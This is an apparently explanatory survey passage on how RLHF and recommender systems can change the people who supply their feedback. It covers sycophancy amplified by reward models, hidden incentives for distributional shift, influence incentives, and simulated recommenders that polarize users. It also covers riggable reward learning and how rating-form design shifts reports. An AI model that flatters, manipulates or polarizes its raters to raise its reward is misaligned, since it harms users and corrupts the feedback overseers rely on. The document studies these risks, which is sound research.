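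If the raters drift until they choose the endorsement 70% of the time, the share of endorsements with k = 5 rises to 95%. A ten-point change in the raters' choices thus produces a thirty-point change in the chatbot's answers. If the raters also use the chatbot, they will read answers that almost always agree with them before they supply the next comparisons. Shapira and colleagues take the raters' bias as given and follow it through one round of training, so they don't model this last step.

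Training can make agreement less common even when raters usually favour it. Bradley-Terry scores depend on the logarithm of the odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose an endorsement beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, unusually good correction only 1% of the time. The endorsement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the corrections have a higher average score, so light training would make endorsements slightly rarer.

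To test whether reward models score agreement above correctness, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or an unjustified challenge to the answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stayed correct, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers also generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing replies scored higher on average, and rarer on the others.

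Optimization amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, which on most of these prompts was the truthful answer. But the prompts came from a benchmark built to provoke sycophancy, so the proportion may differ in ordinary conversations.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because a rater with a mistaken belief will tend to favour replies that share it. They did not test this, but commercial chatbots collect heart and thumb ratings from the same users who wrote the prompts.

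Recruiting more raters would not remove a shift that they all share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise this problem for annotators who work under prolonged stress. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. The same problem could arise among users who have all spent months with the same chatbot.

### Memory, slow change and differences between people

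The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. Under that assumption, if the film site went back to displaying 0, ratings would immediately return to 2. This may be roughly right when people copy a number from a screen. It is much less plausible for someone who has spent a year with a flattering chatbot, because their standards may not recover on the day the company restores an older version.

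Brown and colleagues (2022) added memory by letting the next round's data depend on both the current model and the current data. Suppose film ratings move a tenth of the way towards 2 + 0.5θ each month, and the site retrains monthly, starting from a prediction of 2. The average still ends up at 4, but after 14 months it has only just passed 3. It never moves by more than 0.1 in a month, so someone comparing each month with the last could easily mistake the drift for noise.

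People may also be pulled back towards their earlier views. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user's opinion as a weighted mixture of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the content they have just consumed. A user who clicks on everything settles between their original opinion and the recommended one, while a user who gradually stops clicking returns to their original opinion. That recovery is an assumption of the model, and experiments are needed to test whether people's tastes recover this way.

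Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid assumptions about how people respond by replacing the single stable model with a random choice among the successive versions that a suitable learning method has produced. This mixture is approximately stable, meaning no single model would have done much better on the same data. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, a developer could switch between predictions just below and just above one half. The outcomes would then be an even mix of ones and zeros, for which one half is the best fixed prediction. The result also holds when the data depend on every model deployed so far. The theorem gives a strong guarantee about loss but doesn't limit how much people have changed.

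Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the system. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a mixture of a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't. The unresponsive part makes retraining more stable. If it supplies half the data, people in the other half can respond twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. On the film site, if half the ratings came from people who never saw the predictions, the average would settle at about 2.7 instead of 4. But if the unresponsive part changes quickly, retraining may always lag behind it.

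*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models gradual preference change. A simulated user picks favourites from a model's outputs, the model trains on them, and the user's preferences move a little towards what the model now produces. In an experiment with ten categories of images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the user initially preferred them. With a user who preferred cats, the model shifted towards cats. When 90% of each training batch came from a fixed set of real photographs, the categories stayed close to equal whichever user was choosing.

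The experiment is weaker evidence about changing preferences than it may seem. The user's preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and changing this rate mainly affected how fast they drifted. Most of the lock-in therefore probably came from repeated selection by a user who liked aeroplanes from the start. The experiment also used only one simulated user to represent the average of a population.

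Averages can mislead when people respond differently from one another. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people who supply the data, such as an app's existing users, from the wider population it might serve. In the paper's worst case, existing users come to fit the model's predictions while the wider population moves away from those predictions. The model would then look accurate on data from existing users but work badly for newcomers.

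*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) addresses groups that respond in different and unknown ways. The developer tries slightly different versions of a model and measures how the data change, without needing a theory of each group's behaviour. But the developer then uses those measurements to reduce performative risk. On the film site with the shrinking variance, this would move the prediction from 4 towards 5, because users are easier to predict there.

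## When a training process rewards changing the people who rate it

On the film site with the shrinking variance, displaying 5 would have lowered the loss by changing the users. Ordinary retraining could not find this solution, but a different method might have. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers worked out much of the theory of when training finds such solutions, mostly using mathematical examples and small simulations rather than language models.

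### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its readers' tastes or by making its readers' clicks easier to predict. Readers with unusual tastes might leave (a population change), or the interests of those who stay might narrow (a preference change).

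Some shifts of this kind are welcome. If a collision-warning system works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicts don't happen, which is what its designers wanted. The designers of the news recommender wanted to predict existing readers' clicks better, but the score they chose rewards a readership whose clicks are easier to predict just as much.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three senses of "incentive". An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. On the film site, the incentive to display 5 was present but hidden.

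A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the problem is too hard or because it has too little data. So if a company finds that its recommender doesn't manipulate anyone, the training method may be hiding the incentive, or the model may be too weak to exploit it. If the model is too weak, a stronger one trained the same way could behave differently.

Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding an incentive to change people over rewarding a system for keeping them as they are, because people should still be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

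### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to see which training methods reveal such incentives. The tests are problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the supervised test, the learner guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, in every round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ is exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses 0 has an average total squared error of 2. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for y₂ has an error of about 1.25 on y₂ and none on y₁. This second learner fails the test, even though its total error is lower.

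Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, passed. After each round, it adjusts each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error in that round. A guess of 0.5 for y₂ is too high on average, so the method lowers it towards 0. The benefit for y₁ arrives a round later, and the method does not trace it back to the earlier guess.

The second test uses reinforcement learning. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a whole point. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 points a round, and one that always defects gets −½. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the current round's reward, so it ought to defect. Cooperating fails the test because it represents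 giving up reward now to change the environment for later gain. An ordinary short-sighted learner passed this test too.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method that developers use to tune learning rates and other settings. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then slightly alters every learner's settings. In the supervised test, a learner that happens to guess above 0.5 for y₂ has a low total error, so the method copies it, including the guess. The method also copies agents that happen to cooperate, so they spread in the same way. Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners, and with more frequent copying.

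One explanation is that the copying depends on results from several rounds, even though each learner uses results from only one. This can't fully explain the failures, because they occurred even when copying took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method also picks up a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on its last move too and is now collecting the reward for it, which makes cooperation look profitable.

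They tested each explanation separately. When they replaced the copying with a method that adjusted learners to increase total reward, agents cooperated only if the total covered more than one round. To test the correlation, they removed the population and copying and trained an agent with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. The agent repeated its favoured action most of the time, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earned 0 points, and defection follow defection, which earned −½. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, although it was supposed to ignore the future.

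The remedy they tried, *context swapping*, starts each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves it to the next copy after every round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so a learner that cooperates no longer does better than its competitors. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a small population with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

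A company could reproduce population-based training without intending to. Suppose it gives five versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users for three months, keeps the version with the best final ratings, and develops five new ones from it. If one version has made its users more lenient, that version has an advantage, even if the company trained each version only on the ratings of individual replies. Moving users between versions every day would spread that leniency across all five.

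### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with several types of reader. At each step one reader arrives, the recommender chooses a topic for the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Showing a reader a topic always increases that type of reader's interest in it. Readers become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't.

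The recommender improved faster and became more accurate with population-based training than with ordinary training. The mix of readers and their interests also shifted faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of reader left.

Faster learning alone could cause faster shifts, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. Context swapping had worked very well in the unit tests but did not work well here.

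Krueger and colleagues programmed the readers in this simulation to change, and the readers also shift under ordinary training. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the shift without any change to the score. It can't show how often real news sites change their readers, or by how much.

### Putting the person's standards into the model

In the unit tests, the learner changes a number or its own next reward. Changing the person who gives the reward creates a further difficulty, because that person may judge the outcome differently after the change than they would have before it.

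Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states S, a set of actions A, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function R. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *Dynamic Reward* Markov decision process by adding a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states. Each state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities become

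T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action *a* can change the outside world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ at the same time. A recommendation might use up ten minutes of a reader's evening and also leave him slightly more interested in boxing.

The same event can now have several values, depending on who evaluates it. If a company counts clicks as they happen, the person's standards at each moment decide the reward for that moment. Over H steps, the system's total score is

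U = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ₍H−1₎(step H−1)

Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. A system can increase it by choosing better content for the person as they are now, or by changing θ so that later content gets higher scores. The *optimization horizon*, H, is the number of steps of reward that training takes into account.

People change for many reasons, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it gives a different probability distribution over the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on than inaction would. If a teenager would have lost interest in a band by the summer anyway, her loss of interest does not count as the recommender's influence. An objective has an influence incentive if all its best-scoring policies influence the person.

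Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive includes cases where changing people does nothing for the score. For example, an objective that rewards a recommender only for being unpredictable would create an influence incentive, because the best policy picks content at random and the random content changes readers' interests. Carroll and colleagues include such side effects on purpose, because accidental influence can also do harm.

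Inaction is also hard to define for some products. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### When it pays to change Bob

In one example, Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. In each round the system can either show him conspiracy material, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next round, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. In his original state, he gives inaction 10 points and conspiracy material −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives inaction −100 and conspiracy material 100.

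With a horizon of one round, the system should leave him alone, since 10 is better than −100. With two rounds, showing him the material scores −100 and then 100, for a total of 0, while doing nothing scores 20. With three rounds, the totals are 100 and 30, so showing him the material scores higher. In general, over H rounds, showing him the material every time scores −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing scores 10H, so showing it scores higher whenever H is 3 or more.

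| Rounds | Do nothing | Influence in every round | The same influence, by Bob's original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

The last column never enters the real-time score. By round ten, the system's records show a very satisfied user, and the only sign of trouble is one terrible score in the first round.

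Adding Bob's earlier scores to his later ones assumes that both are on a common scale, and nobody has established that they are. Someone might defend the objective by saying that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored it far below −100, low enough to outweigh all his later scores. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh that, and so on without end. On a real website, Bob would have even less chance to object, because all he can do is not click.

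You also can't tell from the rewards whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same rewards for the conspiracy feed and for an example about Diana, who is lying tired on the couch with her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has started, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy feed, yet the objective scores them identically.

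In another of their examples, the person's tastes don't change at all. She always prefers inaction to influence by 5 points, but influence makes her more generous with her scores:

| | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 0 |
| After the change | 25 | 20 |

Over ten rounds, doing nothing scores 50. Influencing her for nine rounds and then stopping scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward therefore favours a policy that she dislikes both before and after the change, just because it makes her rate more generously.

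Thumbs-up and star ratings can reward a chatbot for making its users lenient. Comparisons between two answers mostly avoid this problem, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between their scores, and a user who raises both scores by 20 points leaves that difference unchanged. But comparisons don't protect against a change like Bob's, which reverses the order of the two scores.

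### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues proved that the pattern in Bob's case holds more widely. Their Theorem 1 covers finite settings without randomness in which the person has two possible reward functions. A particular action moves the person from the old one, θ_old, to the new one, θ_new, and there is no way back. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

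where ε is a positive number and r̄ is the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. The first average begins at s′, the state just after the influence. The maximum is over all policies π₀ that never exert the influence, beginning at the initial state s₀. If the condition holds, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will influence the person.

If a changed person can give higher average scores than the best the system could get from an unchanged one, then changing the person eventually produces a higher total score, however many points the system loses at first, because that loss is fixed and the advantage keeps accumulating. If changing the person loses 1,000 points and gains 1 point a step afterwards, the total is higher after a little over 1,000 steps.

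Bob's case doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because he can go back to his old self. If the change were permanent, the averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply. The theorem shows that an incentive is present at long horizons, but not how long they must be or whether a given training method would reveal the incentive.

A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible. If a habit takes 20 recommendations to form, a system trained over a horizon of only five can't learn to create it. A cautious developer might conclude that the horizon should be as short as possible.

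### Short horizons

Clickbait shows why short horizons are not always safer. Suppose a reader who trusts a site gives 3 points to a clickbait article and 2 to an ordinary one, but after one clickbait article he loses that trust and gives every later article 1 point. A system that maximizes the rating of one article at a time chooses clickbait. A system that maximizes the total over ten articles would get 12 points by starting with clickbait and 20 by showing only ordinary articles, so it would avoid starting with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

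Lengthening the horizon to prevent clickbait may reward a slower kind of influence, such as encouraging compulsive use. There may also be no single horizon beyond which influence is always the best policy. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1, possible but not the best policy from 2 to 5, the best policy from 6 to 15, and again not the best from 16 onwards.

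Even with a horizon of one step, training can reward a system for influencing the rater if the system can affect the rater before the rating. Users rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, and the reply can flatter them or sound more authoritative than it should. Carroll and colleagues therefore think RLHF can reward flattery even when training considers each reply separately.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on how much watching it predicted for the rest of the session. Suppose a company repeatedly deploys such a system, measures how long people watch, and retrains the predictions. The time measured after each video depends on what the system recommended next, so each new version's predictions reflect the previous version's later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions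 are accurate enough, this process converges to the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. The film site's retraining differed because it minimized only the error on the current rating.

Real recommenders may not learn to change their users. Predicting long-term behaviour is difficult, users change for other reasons, and companies often rearrange the recommendations to add variety. But describing a system as choosing one item at a time isn't enough for a developer to show that it ignores the later effects of its choices.

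### Simulated user tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a recommender with a long horizon to see whether it would learn to influence people. They use the term *user tampering* for when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement.

Like Krueger and colleagues, they distinguish what a system could learn from what it does learn. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect the user's interests and can increase its expected reward by doing so. The system "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on interests. A researcher can simulate that condition, but a company can't create it for its real users.

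In the simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for clicks. Each user has a probability of clicking on each kind of source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. When a user sees an article from the opposing side, he becomes more likely to click on articles from his own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

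The system was trained by Q-learning on five types of simulated user. With left-wing users, it learned a three-stage policy. For roughly the first quarter, it showed mainly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now more left-wing than before. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. It did not shift the centrist user's interests, because the simulation included no way to polarize that user.

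A rough calculation shows how the middle stage can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average. If seven such articles raise his interest in left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, they lose 2.1 clicks, but the increase brings in an extra 5.25 over the last 15 recommendations.

The same stages appeared with types of user that were absent from the training data, and when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system several times, it learned a similar policy each time. Yet tampering brought little extra reward. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the system adopted an unsafe policy even though a safer one was almost as good. The comparison policy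 also polarized the user, though, because about a third of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that their environment is far simpler than a real platform. They chose one in which polarizing users could increase engagement, and a learner that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Like the simulated news site, the experiment shows what an engagement objective favours when influence is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often influence happens on real platforms. It also can't distinguish a change in judgement from a change in preference, because its users are modelled only as click probabilities.

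### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The reward rule in these recommenders is fixed, because a click always counts as a click, but RLHF learns its reward rule from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed agents that learn their reward function while trying to score well on it.

Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points to a child who has adopted it, while medicine is worth 1 point to a child who has adopted that instead.

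Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". She can give herself the easier goal by asking her mother, but she learns nothing by asking because she already knew both answers. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with.

Now suppose her parents always agree, but she doesn't know which career they favour. Whichever parent she asks, she discovers the same fact, and she can't alter it. This process is *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the probability of each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations must have the form

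P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum is over the possible environments μ. The environment determines the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about which environment it is in.

A process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. If each parent independently tosses a coin to choose between "banker" and "doctor", the child has a 50% chance of "banker" whichever parent she asks, so she can't improve her odds. But if her mother's coin lands on "banker" and her father's on "doctor", her goal still depends on whom she asks.

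A chess example shows why this gap matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it gets the point if its side loses instead. The chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white victory rather than a black one is one half whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still press it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

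Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also showed that an agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss according to every reward function it is considering, in order to push the process towards the one that is easier to maximize.

In every version of the career example, the child affects her goal only by choosing who answers, and neither parent changes their mind. Similarly, a chatbot whose manner drives away its stricter users gets an easier goal by changing the population that rates it. Learning from ratings would be uninfluenceable only if the ratings revealed facts about what people want that the chatbot couldn't alter. This condition is hard to meet if, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick suggest, people form some of their preferences while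 answering.

RLHF usually limits the problem by keeping the reward model fixed while the chatbot trains, so the chatbot can't alter it during that stage. But if a company refits the reward model every month to ratings from the chatbot's own users, the process as a whole may be riggable. Each month's training still doesn't reward the chatbot for changing next month's raters, so the incentive to change them may stay hidden until the company starts choosing between versions by their results over several months.

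## How the design of a feedback form changes what people report

A company that trains a chatbot on ratings also designs the form that collects them, and the form can change the ratings even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, a low rating might take more effort to give than a high one. Psychologists have also found that people often don't have a settled preference that a form could record.

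### Preferences formed while answering

In the late 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began offering people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One of the pairs in Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, was:

- **Safe bet:** 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points, and 1 in 36 to lose 100
- **Long shot:** 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points, and 25 in 36 to lose 150

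Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of one student's answers about a safe bet worth 386 points on average and a long shot worth 385. He chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair. But when he priced the bets separately, he put the safe bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

This is a *preference reversal*. He chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, so at least one of the two methods does not reveal a stable ranking. He could also lose points if he is willing to trade at his own prices. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and without a bet.

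In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students gave the long shot a higher price every time they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 144 students never reversed in the opposite direction. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not just indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. This makes a long shot look valuable because its prize is large. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and pay more attention to the chances of winning.

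Economists doubted the result because standard theories of choice assume that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes how David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit it. They paid people more to answer carefully, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistent choices. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply usually faces none of these conditions.

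Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, rather than just revealing ones they already had. A *constructed preference* depends on how the question is asked. This limits how far a better form can undo a reporting change, because the rater may have had no judgement to recover before the question.

The design of a form probably changes verdicts most when the options are close in value, as they were in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, which matched the average values of the bets. A rater who compares a correct answer with an obviously wrong one is more likely to give the same verdict on any form.

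### Ratings and comparisons

The experiments on bets are a reason for developers to be careful about mixing ratings with comparisons. One reply might earn more stars than another when users see each alone, yet lose when they see both together. But Slovic reports that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices between bets, depend mostly on the chances of winning, and that these ratings also often conflict with the prices people put on bets. Star ratings and comparisons may therefore agree with each other better than either would with prices.

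Slovic also asked people to adjust two options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they seemed equally good. He later made them choose between the two. If the options were really equal, people should have chosen at random, but they tended to choose the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important. A forced comparison may therefore exaggerate the importance of a reply's most prominent quality.

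The choice of scale can also matter less than one might expect. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, rate the same films again on three different scales, and the users were fairly consistent. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, users preferred finer scales to a thumbs up or down, but the system could make good predictions without them. People may have a stable opinion of a film they have seen, which they don't have of an unfamiliar bet.

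### Three models of what a rater compares

A form can also ask for a particular kind of judgement. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants watched pairs of short drives by a delivery van on a grid and chose one from each pair. Because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring rules, the researchers knew each drive's score and could check whether an algorithm recovered the rules from the choices.

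Three *preference models* describe what a rater might compare:

- *Partial return* is the total reward earned during the drive.
- *Regret* measures how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. For each action *a* in position *s*, it adds V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\* is the best total the van can expect from that position and Q\* is the best it can expect after taking that action.
- *Change in expected return* is the reward earned during the drive plus V\* at the end, minus V\* at the start. It measures how much better or worse the van's prospects have become.

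Suppose a van loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. In three moves, van A picks up two coins but drives away from its destination, while van B drives straight towards it. A now has −1 point and B has −3. From there, A can gain at most 40 more points and B 44, so their best possible totals are 39 and 41. If B has made no mistakes, A's regret is 2 and B's is 0.

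Each model turns the difference into a probability using the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The partial return model predicts that 88% of raters will choose A, and the regret model predicts that 12% will. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret the choice, and might infer from a vote for B that raters dislike coins.

Without chance events, regret and change in expected return always rank two drives from the same starting point the same way, but with chance events they can differ. Suppose a van that is already close to its destination enters a tunnel with a random exit and happens to come out even closer. Change in expected return ranks this van above one that stayed on the road because it ended up in a better place, while regret ranks it below because entering the tunnel was a bad decision.

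### Three ways to change the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared three interventions with control groups. The first displayed each drive's score or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. The second taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The last changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

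The table gives the share of answers that matched the target model's choice.

| Intervention | Target model | Participants (intervention / control) | Match in control group | Match after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train raters | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
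| Train raters | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the quantities had a large effect, but it isn't practical outside an experiment, because a developer who already knew the rewards wouldn't need to learn them from raters. Training worked almost as well, but part of its effect may have come from the wording, because the trained groups also saw a different question, such as which path had "the highest score so far".

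Changing the question alone raised agreement with partial return by about ten points but had no measurable effect on agreement with regret. In a further experiment with random tunnels and ten people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage answers that fit the change in expected return model. Answers did not move significantly towards that model, but they did towards regret. So a change of wording can shift answers in a direction its designers didn't intend.

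Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training carries over to new tasks by training people on the delivery game, then having them judge a spaceship's paths in a game with different scoring rules. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. On a seven-point scale, people trained in regret rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught. Another possible reason is that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

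The change in these experiments was clearly in reporting, because the points for coins, moves and destinations stayed fixed while the answers changed. Participants' own ratings support this. People who had learned to choose the route with the higher score so far mostly followed that rule, though they agreed with it only moderately, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with the regret rule averaged 6.3. Displaying regret is a less clear case. It gave people information about the route that they might not have worked out themselves, so it may have changed their judgement too.

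The results for training and wording need replication. Each group had only nine or ten people, who made about 50 choices each, and the statistical tests treated those choices as independent. One person's choices tend to be similar, so the tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. The three models are also mostly the same when a rater judges a single chatbot reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for long tasks, where a good outcome can follow a bad decision.

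### Abstentions and excluded raters

Participants could also answer "can't tell", and the researchers discarded those answers. In the training experiment, the control group gave this answer 27 times in 500, the group trained in regret 9 times, and the group trained in partial return 3 times. Training people in a rule for choosing evidently made them more willing to choose.

A rule for difficult comparisons may be useful if it resolves real confusion. But when a developer discards abstentions or removes the option to abstain, the data no longer show which comparisons people found difficult. Suppose 40 raters prefer reply A, 20 prefer reply B and 40 can't tell. If the developer discards the abstentions, A wins two-thirds of the remaining comparisons. If the undecided raters had to choose and split evenly, A would win 60%. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that as many raters were undecided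 as preferred A.

A developer also decides whose answers count. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed people who misunderstood the game or preferred a drive that ended in disaster. They removed 33 of 60 participants in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. The filter was meant to remove careless answers, but it can also change the population, because the groups that remain may differ in more than their training. A company that filters its raters for consistency could lose people who disagree with its instructions as well as people who weren't paying attention.

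### Beliefs about what the system can do

Raters' feedback also depends on what they believe about the system. For example, a car that is learning to drive might have a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for an expert driver but much worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may therefore teach it to take a route it can't drive safely.

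Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. They randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and left less room for error.

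People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about two times in three, leaving ties aside. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The experiment therefore shows that two opposite introductions can make raters' preferences differ, but not how far either one shifts them from what they would have been without a video.

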